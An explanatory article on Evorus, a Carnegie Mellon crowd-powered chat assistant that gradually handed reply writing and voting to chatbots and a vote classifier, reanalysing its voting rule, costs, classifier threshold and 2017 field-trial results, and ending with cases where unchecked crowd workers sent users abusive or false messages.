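# Evorus and the gradual automation of a crowd-powered conversational assistant

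## Chorus, the assistant run entirely by crowd workers

Evorus was a text assistant that Ting-Hao (Kenneth) Huang, Joseph Chee Chang and Jeffrey Bigham built at Carnegie Mellon University and presented in April 2018 at CHI, an academic conference on human-computer interaction. Users typed questions on any subject into a chat window. Paid online workers wrote and chose most of the replies, while software took over some of both tasks. Huang was first author of the paper and wrote his doctoral dissertation on the project; Bigham was senior author and chaired the dissertation committee. Evorus was a layer on top of Chorus, an older assistant in which people wrote and chose all the replies, and it kept Chorus's chat window, voting and method of paying workers.

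Crowd workers are people who take short paid jobs online, often for a few cents each. Chorus hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that lists small tasks at fixed prices for any qualified worker to accept. Most tasks there, like labeling a batch of images, can wait for hours. A few research systems had shown that workers could also respond while someone waited. Through VizWiz, which Bigham helped create, workers answered more than 100,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs.

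Chorus relied on people because software could not yet do the job. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) pointed out in *Evorus* that Siri and Alexa handled only the commands their makers had programmed for particular subjects, and that users had to learn the right phrasings from books and Amazon's promotional emails. Amazon was offering $1 million for a program that could keep up a social conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of 4 out of 5. Huang (2018) reported in *A Crowd-Powered Conversational Assistant That Automates Itself Over Time* that by November 2017 the winning teams' programs averaged a little over ten minutes and a rating of 3.17. Language models now answer open questions in seconds without human workers.

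### The laboratory version

Chorus began as a prototype at the University of Rochester, where Bigham then worked. *Chorus*, a paper by Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues for the 2013 UIST conference on user interfaces, describes a test of whether a changing group of strangers could pass for one competent assistant. Twelve people played the users and followed loose scripts, asking for help finding things to do in Houston that were not too touristy, a dog suited to a small apartment, or a lasagna recipe with no red meat. A hundred workers took part as the assistant.

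The workers fully answered 92.85% of the users' questions. On-topic messages made up 88.3% of all those the workers proposed and 95.6% of those that won a majority vote and reached the user. These percentages probably overstate the system's performance a little, since the questions came from scripts and four of the paper's authors graded the messages.

A single worker failed in a third of the trials, either by not responding or by exceeding the 30-minute limit, while groups met the user's goal every time. A single worker took 103 seconds on average to respond to a question, compared with 50 for a group that voted on messages and 45 for a group whose messages went straight to the user, so voting added about five seconds. Users who searched Google themselves finished in under five minutes, compared with an average of more than eleven for a Chorus conversation, though most of them said they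 preferred what Chorus gave them.

### How a reply reached the user

The public version of Chorus opened on May 20, 2016, as a contact in Google Hangouts, then Google's messaging service. In one conversation from Huang's dissertation, a user in Pittsburgh wrote that they were looking for a cat sitter for December.

When a user sent a message, a program stored it. If the user had no open conversation, the program posted a task on Mechanical Turk and sent an automatic note saying that a reply might take a few minutes. New workers who accepted the task first completed a short tutorial. Workers then saw a web page with the conversation in the middle and a "fact board" at the side, where they could record details such as the user's location for workers who joined later. They could also read the user's earlier conversations.

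Any worker could propose a reply, called a candidate, which the user could not yet see. The other workers could upvote it or, in the later interface, downvote it. Once a candidate had enough votes, it became an accepted message and appeared in Hangouts as if one assistant had written it. The later interface then cleared the remaining candidates from the workers' screens so that nobody could vote through an answer that was no longer relevant. Because this could remove a good reply that a worker had spent several minutes writing, the page kept each worker's last five proposals for resending.

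The workers handling the cat-sitting request asked for a zip code and dates, suggested a pet-sitting site, and warned that most services cater to dogs. The user then asked for an automatic feeder instead. The workers found one, along with a water fountain, and pointed out that somebody would still have to clean the litter box during the eleven days. Their messages were not always consistent. One said cats were happy alone for days at a time, and a later one said they could be left for only a day. But the workers adapted when the request changed, and they raised a problem the user had not thought of.

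Workers earned points that became bonus pay on top of a small fixed fee. Under the scheme Evorus used, they earned 100 points for an upvote, another 500 if the message was then accepted, and 1,000 for proposing an accepted message. Lasecki and colleagues had explained that equal pay for every action would bring in many poor replies, so most of the money should depend on other workers' agreement. Because any upvote earned points, the occasional spammer could still make some money by upvoting indiscriminately. Workers also earned points for waiting, because a user might fall silent for minutes at a time. The conversation closed when two workers had declared it over, or after a timeout.

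### The acceptance rule

The laboratory version had required a majority of the workers present. The public version lowered the bar to 40% of them, and Evorus inherited that threshold. In Evorus a candidate went to the user as soon as

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × active workers

where the active workers are those present in the conversation when the candidate is proposed. A worker who proposed a candidate automatically upvoted it, and that vote counted. Huang and colleagues gave a downvote half the weight of an upvote because they wanted the system to lean toward sending more replies.

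A conversation started with one worker and took at most five, so it is easy to work out every case.

| Active workers | Vote weight needed | Upvotes needed, proposer's included | Upvotes needed against one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | no one else present |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | sent before anyone can object |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |

With one or two workers present, the proposer's own vote is enough to send a message. The designers accepted these unchecked messages because the user would otherwise have had to wait for a third worker. With three to five workers, one other worker has to agree. Two people in a full conversation of five can therefore send a message that the other three have not endorsed, whereas the old majority rule required three votes.

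The system sent a message as soon as its votes reached the threshold, so a downvote counted only if it arrived before then. With four or five workers present, two upvotes were enough to send a message, but a downvote cast before the second upvote raised the requirement to three.

During the Evorus deployment, an average of 3.56 workers were active when a worker proposed a message, and at least three were active for 77.56% of such messages. For the remaining 22% or so, only one or two workers were active, so no second person had to approve the message. Many of these messages must have come early in a conversation, when workers were still arriving.

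### Speed and cost

*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) covers the first month of public use. Fifty-nine volunteers held 320 sessions, averaging 10.63 minutes and about 26 messages each. The workers' votes held back roughly one proposed message in ten, compared with three in ten in the laboratory study. This decrease would be expected with a lower threshold and smaller groups.

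The first reply from a worker took 72 seconds on average. A quarter of conversations got one within 30 seconds and 88% within two minutes, but a few users waited more than five minutes. Chorus was slower than ordinary instant messaging between people, for which the team cited an average of 24 seconds. The delay was perhaps tolerable for requests such as finding a cat sitter, where the user could do something else while waiting.

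Each session cost $5.05. Whenever a user started a conversation, the system offered ten places at $0.20 each, which came to $2.80 with Amazon's 40% fee. Bonuses made up the rest. The known way to get faster replies was a retainer, a pool of workers paid to stand by. Keeping ten workers on retainer at $0.20 per half hour, with a 20% fee, would have cost $115.20 a day before bonuses, or about $3,500 a month. Hiring workers for each conversation cost $28.90 a day before bonuses. Chorus had about ten sessions a day, and at these rates a retainer would have been cheaper only above about forty.

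The team soon settled on a mixture. The system hired slightly more workers than a conversation needed, kept the extra workers waiting for the next conversation, and posted fewer new places when someone was already waiting. Together with changes to the points, this cut the cost by more than half, to $2.29 per session, while the average wait for a first reply rose by about half, to 110 seconds.

Even the lower figure included a good deal of idle time. Huang found that over ten months of this arrangement, 46% of the places that workers accepted never led to a conversation. The arrangement also relied on very low pay for waiting, about $0.25 for 33 minutes. Most of the 101 experienced workers who answered his survey did other tasks while they waited, and respondents disliked the waiting rate more than anything else about the job. A fairer rate would have made Chorus more expensive, and two dollars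 or more for a ten-minute chat was already too much for a service with millions of users.

### Two ways to replace the workers

Chorus could hold open-ended conversations, but it was too slow and too expensive for wide use. Automation was the obvious remedy, and by early 2017 the team had most of a year of logs of what users had asked, what workers had answered and which answers other workers had approved.

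In the Evorus paper, Huang and colleagues thought that training a complete replacement on those logs, and switching over once it was good enough, was a poor plan for a general assistant. They granted that it could work for a single subject, such as booking, or for small talk. But users of a general assistant might bring up anything, each subject would need many examples of its own, and the logs yielded fewer than four thousand usable user messages. A full replacement would also be useless until it could do the whole job, so the team would have had to pay workers to produce training data for a long time before trying any of the automation on a real user.

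The other plan was to keep the working system and automate it one piece at a time. In their 2013 paper, Lasecki and colleagues had already suggested that a program might work alongside the crowd, proposing replies or voting like any other worker. Chorus was well suited to this because writing and voting were already separate jobs. A program that could only answer questions about the weather could propose a reply when weather came up and stay out of the way otherwise. Workers could ignore any nonsense it proposed, and their votes would show which of its replies were good. Users would have a working assistant from the first day, and their questions would supply the data for the next improvement.

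Automating gradually had drawbacks. Workers had to be paid for as long as the software needed them, so savings would come slowly. Safety also depended on the voting, which made it reasonable to let weak programs take part, and automating the votes would remove some of that protection. Huang, Chang and Bigham chose this approach anyway, and in March 2017 they switched on the first automated parts in the running system.

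## How Evorus passed writing and voting to software

Evorus let software share both of the workers' jobs, writing and voting. Chatbots wrote candidate replies, and a vote bot upvoted candidates that workers had written.

A developer could connect a chatbot through a simple web interface. Evorus sent the chatbot the conversation so far, and the chatbot returned one suggested reply, which appeared on the workers' screens with a green label marking it as a bot's. Huang and colleagues started with four chatbots for general talk. Filler Bot picked at random from 13 stock phrases. Interview Bot searched 767 transcripts of television interviews with celebrities for a line that might fit. Cleverbot, an existing third-party chatbot, drew on more than 200 million of its own past conversations. Chorus Bot reused replies that workers had given to earlier users. In September 2017 the team added two chatbots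 for single tasks. Yelp Bot suggested restaurants, and Weather Bot reported the weather in a city the user named.

### Choosing which chatbots to call

At first Evorus simply called one of the four chatbots at random. The team hoped that thousands of businesses would eventually connect chatbots of their own, and workers could not have read a suggestion from each of them after every message. In September the team therefore switched on a selector, which scored every chatbot whenever a user wrote something:

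score = acceptance rate × similarity of the message to those the chatbot has answered well

The acceptance rate was

(accepted messages from the chatbot + 24.9) ÷ (user messages since the chatbot came online + 24.9 + 58.1)

The constants give each new chatbot an invented record, as though workers had already accepted its replies to 24.9 of 83 user messages, a rate of 0.3. Without this record, a chatbot's rate would drop to zero if its first suggestion was not accepted. The team chose 0.3 because workers in a pilot had accepted about 41% of the chatbots' suggestions when one vote was enough, and the new version would require two. Real votes gradually outweigh the invented record. If a chatbot has 40 accepted messages after its first 100 user messages, its rate is 64.9 ÷ 183, or 0.35.

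The denominator counts every user message since the chatbot came online, including those for which Evorus never called it. This lowers the rates of specialized chatbots. Suppose Weather Bot has been online for 100 user messages, Evorus has called it for ten of them, and workers have accepted six of its replies. Although workers accepted most of what it proposed, its rate has fallen from 0.3 to 30.9 ÷ 183, or 0.17, because most users were talking about something else.

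To measure similarity, Evorus used GloVe, a published table that represents each word as a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Averaging the lists for all the words in a message gives one point in a 200-dimensional space. Evorus kept one central point for the messages each chatbot had answered successfully and another for all user messages, and calculated

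similarity = distance to the center of all messages ÷ (distance to the chatbot's center + distance to the center of all messages)

A question about rain in Boston might lie 4 units from the center of all messages and 1 unit from Weather Bot's center, for a similarity of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. A small-talk chatbot that has answered messages on many topics has a center close to that of all messages, so the two distances are about equal and its similarity is about 0.5 whatever the user writes.

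If both chatbots are new, Weather Bot scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on the Boston question and the small-talk chatbot scores 0.15, so Weather Bot wins. But once Weather Bot's rate has fallen to 0.17, it scores just under 0.14 and loses to the small-talk chatbot, even though the question is about rain. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so a specialist whose rate falls below half that of a generalist has almost no chance of ranking first on any subject.

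The selector partly remedied this by always calling one of the other chatbots at random along with the top-ranked one. With six chatbots, each lower-ranked one had about a one-in-five chance of being called, and workers' votes on its suggestion could raise its rate again. If Evorus had called only the top chatbot, one that slipped down the ranking might never have been called again, and its rate would have kept falling with every message. Learning systems often include occasional tries of unpromising options for the same reason. The risk was fairly low in Evorus, where a bad suggestion mostly just took up a little of the workers' attention.

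New chatbots also needed a center before they had answered anything. A developer could supply sample messages, and Huang wrote three each for Yelp Bot and Weather Bot, such as "Any restaurant recommendations in NYC?" If the developer supplied none, Evorus set the distance to the chatbot's center at zero, which made the similarity 1 for every message. The chatbot would then outrank almost everything else at first, and workers would quickly cast some votes on it.

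Choosing a chatbot by topic works only if the chatbot has a topic. Huang gave the example of a negotiation bot, which might help with a salary, a house or a used car and so would not clearly belong to any one topic. Small-talk chatbots had the same problem. Choosing among language models, now known as routing, often relies on a similar method. Some of the routers described in *RouteJudge* (2026) compare a new query with examples on which each model has already been tried.

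### Reusing old replies

The team built Chorus Bot to reuse answers it had already paid for. Using Chorus logs from May 2016 to March 2017, they paired each user message with the replies that workers had accepted with no downvotes. They removed messages from known malicious workers and users, and conversations in which the user was a co-author or collaborator. This left 3,814 user messages, each with one to five replies.

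When a user sent a new message, Chorus Bot converted it to a point, as the selector did, and looked for the nearest old messages. For variety, it chose at random between the two best-matching replies and proposed one. An earlier short paper by Huang and colleagues reported a conversation in which a user mentioned going to Madison for the weekend and the bot replied, "There are several interesting things to do there." The reply was relevant, but general enough to fit a trip to almost any city.

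More specific replies were riskier. Averaging the words discards their order and blurs small differences, so a question about today's weather in Boston lies very close to the same question about Austin. Even an exact match can produce a wrong answer if the old reply was about last year's weather. The search also used only the user's latest message, so a follow-up like "what about Sunday?" contained almost no information to match. Chorus Bot did not check for these problems and depended on the workers to ignore or downvote replies that did not fit.

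As Huang pointed out, a system that retrieves old replies improves as its logs grow, without retraining. But it can only offer replies that are already in the collection. Companies that run language models now similarly reuse answers to save computing costs, a practice called semantic caching. *MemBoost* (2026) describes the same hazard, in which a system returns an old answer to a question that only looks similar, and *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) treats whether an old answer is valid for a new request as a separate decision.

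### Training the vote bot

The vote bot was a classifier, a program trained on labeled examples to sort items into categories. It estimated whether workers would approve a candidate. According to the earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, it joined the live system in about the third week, after the chatbots.

The logs recorded which candidates had reached users, but this was a poor guide to quality. Some good candidates had expired because the conversation moved on, and some bad ones had gone out unchecked early in a conversation. The team therefore kept only the clearer cases, using accepted messages with no downvotes as upvote examples and expired messages with at least one downvote as downvote examples. They left out everything sent while too few workers were present for a real vote. From seven months of logs, they got 1,682 upvote examples and 674 downvote examples.

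The team evaluated the classifier by repeatedly training it on nine tenths of the examples and testing it on the remaining tenth. For upvotes, its recall was 0.982, meaning it upvoted 98.2% of the candidates that workers had approved. Its precision was 0.740, meaning workers had approved 74% of the candidates it upvoted.

These figures overstate how well the classifier worked. Since 71.4% of the examples were upvotes, a program that upvoted everything would have had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.714. The classifier was only slightly more discriminating. It recognized just 13.4% of the downvote examples, which Huang and colleagues thought might be because there were too few of them. They let the vote bot upvote but never downvote.

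Programs that grade answers still have this problem. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model score its own answers, and automatically approved those that scored above 0.5. This approved nearly all the correct answers, but only 82% of the approved answers were correct, compared with 80% of all the model's answers. A separate classifier that read the model's internal state approved 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it approved were correct.

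The Evorus classifier used features such as a candidate's length, the time since the user's last message, and the content of the candidate and the surrounding conversation. But the three features that best predicted approval all concerned the worker who had proposed the candidate. The strongest was the share of that worker's messages accepted so far in the conversation, followed by the number that had failed in the conversation and the number that had failed since the user last wrote. Content also mattered, as 13 of the top 20 features were individual numbers from the word vectors. The classifier did not check whether a reply was true, so a worker with a good record who made a factual mistake would probably still have got the upvote.

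### Setting the confidence threshold

The classifier also gave each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1. The team could make the vote bot more selective by having it vote only when the confidence exceeded a threshold, which they chose using the workers' points.

If the vote bot upvotes a candidate that workers would have chosen anyway, it replaces one worker's vote. This saves the 600 points that worker would have earned, 100 for the upvote and 500 for the acceptance. If it upvotes a candidate that workers would not have chosen, the extra vote may not be enough to send the message, and then nothing happens. If it is enough, the result is a misfire, in which the user gets a reply that should not have gone out and Evorus awards 1,000 points to the worker who wrote it and 500 to each worker who upvoted it.

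To estimate how often this would happen, Huang and colleagues ran the classifier on logged messages that they had not used for training. Of those it chose to upvote, 69.2% would have gone to the user with one extra vote, and an average of 0.569 workers had upvoted each one. The expected loss from a bad vote was therefore

0.692 × (500 × 0.569 + 1,000) = 888.874 points

This is a rough estimate, since some of those messages were probably good ones. The team then calculated the points saved per message as

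600 × share of good candidates upvoted − 888.874 × share of bad candidates upvoted

By this formula, the best threshold was 0.65. The researchers chose 0.7 to be slightly more cautious, which gave a precision of 0.823 and a recall of 0.745.

The share of bad candidates that the classifier upvoted can be calculated from the paper's other figures, though the paper does not list it. With no threshold, the classifier upvoted about 1,652 of the 1,682 good examples. Its precision was 0.740, so it must have cast about 2,232 upvotes in total. It therefore upvoted about 580 of the 674 bad examples, or 86.1%, and the formula gives a loss of 176 points per message. At the 0.7 threshold, it upvoted about 270 bad examples, or 40%, and the formula gives a gain of 92 points.

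The threshold thus seems to turn a loss into a gain, but the formula leaves out how common good and bad candidates are, which amounts to assuming equal numbers of each. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the standard calculation, which multiplies each term by the frequency of that kind of case. They also remark that most published work on the subject used an unweighted version, like the Evorus team's. Weighting the terms by the training shares, 71.4% good and 28.6% bad, changes the result considerably. The sums in the last two columns below use the Evorus paper's figures but do not appear in it.

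| Rule for upvoting | Good candidates upvoted | Bad candidates upvoted | Points saved per message, unweighted | Points saved per message, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote everything | 100% | 100% | −289 | 174 |
| Classifier, no threshold | 98.2% | 86.1% | −176 | 202 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 74.5% | 40.0% | 92 | 217 |

With the weights included, even upvoting everything would have saved points, and the threshold saved only about 15 points more than the classifier did without it. Live conversations may have had a larger share of bad candidates than the training examples, which left out candidates that expired without a downvote, and in that case the threshold would have saved more. But its main benefit was probably to users, since it cut the share of bad candidates that got an automatic upvote by more than half.

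### What a bad reply cost

The formula did not include that benefit. Huang and colleagues recognized that a misfire would disturb the conversation, but they counted only the bonus pay it would waste.

A rule derived in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much harm to the user would justify the threshold of 0.7. The rule is for programs that must either act or hand a decision to a person. If a program's confidence is accurate, it should act only when that confidence is above a break-even point, which depends on how much is lost by making an error and how much is lost by asking a person. With 600 points to gain from a good vote and 889 to lose from a bad one, the break-even point is 889 ÷ 1,489, or about 0.60. For 0.7 to be the right threshold, each bad vote would have to do the user harm worth about 740 points on top of the wasted bonuses.

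Workers waiting for a conversation earned 4,000 points, worth about five cents, in 33 minutes. If points earned in conversations converted to pay at the same rate, 740 points were worth slightly less than one cent. That might be a fair price for awkward small talk, but it seems too low for wrong advice about how long a cat can stay home alone.

### Which votes had to come from people

Besides the threshold, the vote bot was subject to another restraint in the spring of 2017: a candidate it upvoted also needed at least one upvote from a person. Huang and colleagues did not specify whether workers' automatic upvotes for their own candidates met this requirement. If they did, the vote bot and the worker who wrote a reply could send it without anyone else's approval, even in a conversation with three to five workers. The vote bot also skipped any candidate that repeated something the same worker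 had already proposed without success, which the team took as a strong sign of a bad reply.

The strictest limit on the vote bot was that it never voted on messages from chatbots, so software could not both write a reply and help approve it. A chatbot's suggestion needed an upvote from one worker to reach the user, and from September 2017 it needed upvotes from two. The team did not explain this limit, but the classifier was trained only on messages written by people, and its most useful features described the worker who wrote each message. It would have had little basis for judging messages from Cleverbot.

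## What the 2017 field trial found

Huang, Chang and Bigham tested the automation on the assistant's ordinary users, who could not tell from the chat window whether it was on. The users were unpaid volunteers who had answered emails to university mailing lists or posts on social media, and they could ask about anything as often as they liked. Between March and September 17, 2017, 80 of them held 281 conversations.

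Phase 1, from March to May, used the four general chatbots and the vote bot. Evorus called one chatbot at random every half minute, and one worker's upvote was enough to send its suggestion. The team then switched off all automation until late August, calling this the Control Phase. Phase 2 began in early September with the learned selection of chatbots, and Yelp Bot and Weather Bot joined two days later. Evorus now called two chatbots every ten seconds, and a suggestion needed upvotes from two workers.

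Phase 1 had 113 conversations, the Control Phase had 129, and Phase 2 had 39. The automation ran in a random half of the Phase 2 conversations, so software took part in about 133 of all 281 conversations, or slightly less than half.

Phase 2 was the only part of the trial with a randomized comparison. The main results compare Phase 1, in spring, with the Control Phase, in summer. The two phases had partly different users, many of them probably students, who may have wanted different things during the vacation. Differences between the phases could therefore have causes other than the automation.

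### How much of the work moved

| Average | Control Phase | Phase 1 | Phase 2, automated half |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per conversation | 8.73 | 9.90 | 10.68 |
| Accepted messages from workers, per conversation | 12.98 | 13.58 | 15.74 |
| Accepted messages from chatbots, per conversation | 0 | 1.93 | 2.40 |
| Chatbots' share of accepted messages | 0 | 12.44% | 13.25% |
| Workers' upvotes per accepted message | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.90 |
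| Vote bot's upvotes per accepted message | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Cost per accepted message | $0.211 | $0.142 | not reported |

Chatbots supplied 12.44% of accepted messages, or about one in eight. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2020) gives the correct figures per conversation, 13.58 accepted messages from workers and 1.93 from chatbots. The Evorus paper by Huang and colleagues and the dissertation both misprint these as 13.6 and 13.58, which would make the chatbots' share about half.

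The chatbots' share of messages hardly changed during the trial. In their earlier short paper, Huang and colleagues reported 12.84% for the first three weeks, although their counts of 149 chatbot messages and 896 worker messages give 14.3%. The trial was a poor test of whether Evorus could automate itself over time, as it was meant to, because Evorus chose chatbots at random throughout Phase 1, and Phase 2 lasted about two weeks.

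The chatbots' messages did not replace workers' messages one for one. Workers wrote slightly more accepted messages per conversation in Phase 1 than in the Control Phase, partly because users wrote more too. The number of accepted worker messages per user message fell about 8%, from 1.49 in the Control Phase to 1.37 in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it was 1.47, almost the same as without automation. Some of the chatbots' messages were stock phrases such as "Thanks," which a worker could have typed in a second or two.

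### Votes

Workers cast 13.81% fewer upvotes per accepted message in Phase 1 than in the Control Phase, but the difference could have been due to chance. The standard deviations in the paper appear to describe averages for whole conversations, because the one for automatic upvotes, 0.18, is too small for single messages, which either get an automatic upvote or don't. If so, the decrease of 0.17 upvotes is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

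The vote bot probably caused only part of the decrease. The earlier short paper measures its effect more directly, by comparing the system with chatbots alone to the system after the vote bot joined. Workers' upvotes fell 6%, from 1.19 to 1.12 per accepted message, while the vote bot added 0.12. Automatic votes therefore did not replace workers' votes one for one, though the vote bot had been running for only a week.

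In Phase 2, workers cast 1.90 upvotes per accepted message, compared with 1.23 in the Control Phase. The new requirement of two votes for a chatbot's suggestion would have raised the average, but it cannot explain most of the increase. If workers' own messages had still received 1.23 upvotes each, the chatbots' messages would have needed more than six each to produce that average, and a conversation had at most five workers. Something else must have changed, perhaps the number of workers present or how readily they voted. Huang and colleagues regarded the Phase 2 settings as experimental and did not compare them in detail with the Control Phase. They also did not report upvotes for the half of the September conversations that ran without automation, which would have been the best comparison.

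### Cost

The cost of an accepted message fell by 32.76%, from $0.211 to $0.142. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Crowd Workers, AI Make Conversational Agents Smarter* (Spice, 2018), reported a 33% reduction and quoted Bigham as saying that the project had "hit a sweet spot."

But Phase 1 conversations also contained more messages. Multiplying the cost per message by the average number of messages gives about $2.74 per conversation in the Control Phase and $2.20 in Phase 1, a saving of roughly 20%. Both estimates are reasonably close to the average of $2.48 per Chorus session that Spice reported.

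The saving per user message was about 29%. This is the fairer figure if users in Phase 1 simply had more to ask, but it overstates the saving if the chatbots prompted some of the extra messages. They may have, since one of Filler Bot's stock replies was "Can you provide some more details?"

It is also doubtful that automation produced the whole saving. At 1,000 points for writing an accepted message and 600 for upvoting one, the workers' points for each accepted message come to

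Control Phase: 1,000 + 1.23 × 600 = 1,738

Phase 1: 0.8756 × 1,000 + 1.06 × 600 = 1,512

In Phase 1, the 1,000 points applied only to the 87.56% of messages that workers wrote. The decrease was 13%, much less than the 33% decrease in cost.

The remaining costs were mostly fixed fees and pay for waiting. If these had stayed the same for each conversation, dividing them among 15.5 messages instead of 13 would have reduced them by 16% per message. A 13% decrease in one part of the cost and a 16% decrease in the rest cannot produce a 33% decrease overall. The spring conversations must have been cheaper in some other way, such as needing fewer workers or less paid waiting, and this may have had nothing to do with the chatbots. Huang and colleagues did not break the cost down, so it is impossible to tell.

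### Speed

Delay was one of the two problems automation was supposed to solve, but the team reported no response times for any phase. The chatbots could not have done much about the longest delay, the wait for the first worker to arrive, because a chatbot's suggestion still needed a worker's upvote. The chatbots might have shortened the gaps later in a conversation.

### Whether the replies stayed as good

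Huang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that Evorus could automate itself "without compromising conversation quality." Their main evidence was outsiders' ratings of 54 conversations in which at least one chatbot message had reached the user and a matching set of 46 in which none had. Eight Mechanical Turk workers rated each conversation on four scales from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Without automatic replies | With automatic replies | Difference |
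|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.47 | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 3.74 | −0.30 |
| Responsiveness | 3.88 | 3.52 | −0.36 |
| Comfort | 3.56 | 3.66 | +0.10 |

Huang and colleagues described these results as similar and concluded that the automatic components "did not make conversations worse." Huang repeated the conclusion in *On Automating Conversations*. But the ratings for clarity and responsiveness fell by 0.3 or more, while the other two rose by only 0.1. One would expect chatbots that often ignored the context to cause problems with both clarity and responsiveness.

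The team gave no significance tests or standard deviations for these ratings. With samples of this size, the decrease in responsiveness would be statistically significant if the standard deviation of the conversations' average ratings was below about 0.9, and the decrease in clarity if it was below about 0.76. Both seem quite possible, since each conversation's rating was an average over eight people. Even if neither decrease was significant, that would not show quality had stayed the same, because a sample of 100 conversations can easily miss a moderate difference.

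A rating for a whole conversation is also not very sensitive to a bad reply. The typical Phase 1 conversation had about two chatbot messages among more than fifteen, and the workers' messages could make up for a poor one. The ratings are reassuring about users' overall experience at that level of automation, but they do not show that quality would hold up if chatbots wrote half the messages.

The second piece of evidence was a survey of users at the end of each conversation in Phase 2. Thirteen responded. The four who had used the automated version rated it 4.50 out of 5 on average, and the nine who had talked only to workers gave an average of 4.00. The difference was not significant.

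The averages and standard deviations determine the individual scores, assuming users gave whole numbers. The automated version received two 4s and two 5s. The version without automation received seven 4s, one 3 and one 5. If one user of the automated version had answered 3 instead of 5, the averages would have been equal. There is no sign in the survey that users disliked the automation, but a survey this small could have detected only a severe problem.

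Huang and colleagues also argued, independently of these numbers, that even a weak chatbot could do little harm because workers checked every suggestion. They contrasted Evorus with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that users soon manipulated into repeating offensive material. They thought Evorus was less likely to go wrong in this way, and they saw nothing like it in their trial.

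This is a good argument for trying imperfect software with real users, and the trial supports it in one respect, since people used the system for months without any reported catastrophe from a chatbot. But how well the system maintained quality depended on which suggestions the workers approved.

### What the workers approved

During Phase 1, 72.04% of the messages that workers proposed reached the user. Among the chatbots, the rate was 41.67% for Filler Bot, 33.33% for Interview Bot, and 30.99% for both Chorus Bot and Cleverbot.

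The comparison slightly favors the workers because the roughly 22% of their messages written with only one or two workers present needed no second vote. If all of those were sent, the acceptance rate for the rest was about 64%, still well above that of any chatbot.

Surprisingly, the most successful chatbot was Filler Bot, which picked stock phrases at random. When a user discussing wildfire smoke near Emory University asked exactly where the fires were, Filler Bot's request for more details was sent to the user. An assistant might plausibly write that, but it didn't answer the question and gave the user more to do. Chorus Bot tried to match its replies to the question, which gave it more ways to be visibly wrong. When a user asked how many people "here" liked bubble tea, it suggested asking for their feedback when talking with them.

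The voting system favored bland replies that would be acceptable almost anywhere. Workers judged each candidate separately, without having to compare it with the best available answer, and an upvote on an accepted message earned the same points whether the message was useful or merely harmless. Requiring a second vote seems to have helped, because in Phase 2 Chorus Bot overtook Filler Bot and had the highest acceptance rate of the four general chatbots.

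In a later chapter of the dissertation, Huang compared a much lower acceptance rate for the chatbots, 5% to 15%, with the workers' 72.04%. Huang did not say which phase the chatbot figures came from, but they can hardly describe Phase 1, when every chatbot was above 30%. They fit Phase 2, which required a second vote and in which chatbots made suggestions far more often. The comparison therefore seems to combine chatbot figures from September with a worker figure from the spring.

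If so, workers had to look through several times as many chatbot suggestions in Phase 2 for about half an extra accepted message per conversation. At the Phase 1 acceptance rates, 1.93 accepted messages per conversation would have taken about five or six suggestions. At an acceptance rate of 5% to 15%, the 2.40 accepted messages in Phase 2 would have taken between 16 and 48. Neither the chatbots' share of messages nor the count of upvotes reflects this extra effort.

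### The weather and restaurant chatbots

The researchers also checked whether the selector called the two specialized chatbots at the right times. They labeled the user messages about weather or restaurants in the automated half of Phase 2, then compared the labels with the chatbot Evorus had ranked first for each message. They did not consider whether the chatbot gave a good answer.

| Chatbot | Precision: share of its first-place rankings that were on topic | Recall: share of on-topic messages for which it ranked first |
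|---|---|---|
| Weather Bot | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Yelp Bot | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Evorus never ranked Weather Bot first for a message about something else, but it missed more than half of the messages about weather and four out of five about restaurants. Huang and colleagues attributed this to each chatbot starting with only three sample messages, and expected recall to rise as the chatbots answered more questions. That may be right, but the data end too soon to show it, and the automated half had only about 200 user messages. Recall could also have fallen, since a specialist chatbot's acceptance rate dropped whenever users talked about other subjects.

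When the selection worked, workers and software could complement each other. One user asked about the weather in Afghanistan, which was too vague for Weather Bot. A worker asked which city, the user answered "Kabul," and Weather Bot gave a forecast of clouds and a few showers, with a high of 79°F and a 30% chance of rain.

Another user asked for a summary of the new iPhone's features. Workers had already sent several messages about the iPhone X when a chatbot added, "There is no iPhone 7," although Apple had released the iPhone 7 a year earlier. The workers kept listing features, and after the user thanked them, one wrote, "Some Auto replies don't even make sense."

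Huang and colleagues did not name the chatbot responsible. The sentence looks like a reply Chorus Bot might have reused, since its collection of old replies began in May 2016, before the iPhone 7 existed. The researchers called such errors rare but gave no count, and wrote that workers usually ignored or downvoted invalid suggestions. But two workers must have upvoted this one, since Apple announced the iPhone X on September 12, 2017, during Phase 2.

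## Where crowd oversight failed, and what language models changed

The workers who approved the false statement about the iPhone were probably careless. Others got bad messages through because they were bored, angry or trying to make money. The team learned of several ways around the voting during the public deployment, which lasted about two years, until 2018, and had more than 420 users and 2,200 conversations.

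### Workers with nobody to check them

When only one or two workers had joined a conversation, either could send the user anything. Huang and colleagues described, in their paper on the first month, a user who asked how to back up a database and got a link to a comedy clip. When the user complained, the reply was "but it's funny," followed by an insult. Another user was discussing time management in academia when a worker brought up "your crippling fear of never finding a job."

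The team found only these two cases of deliberate sabotage or abuse by workers in the first month and in all its earlier tests. The paper does not give the number of workers present. Other workers had just been making suggestions in the second conversation, so the insults may even have received a second vote.

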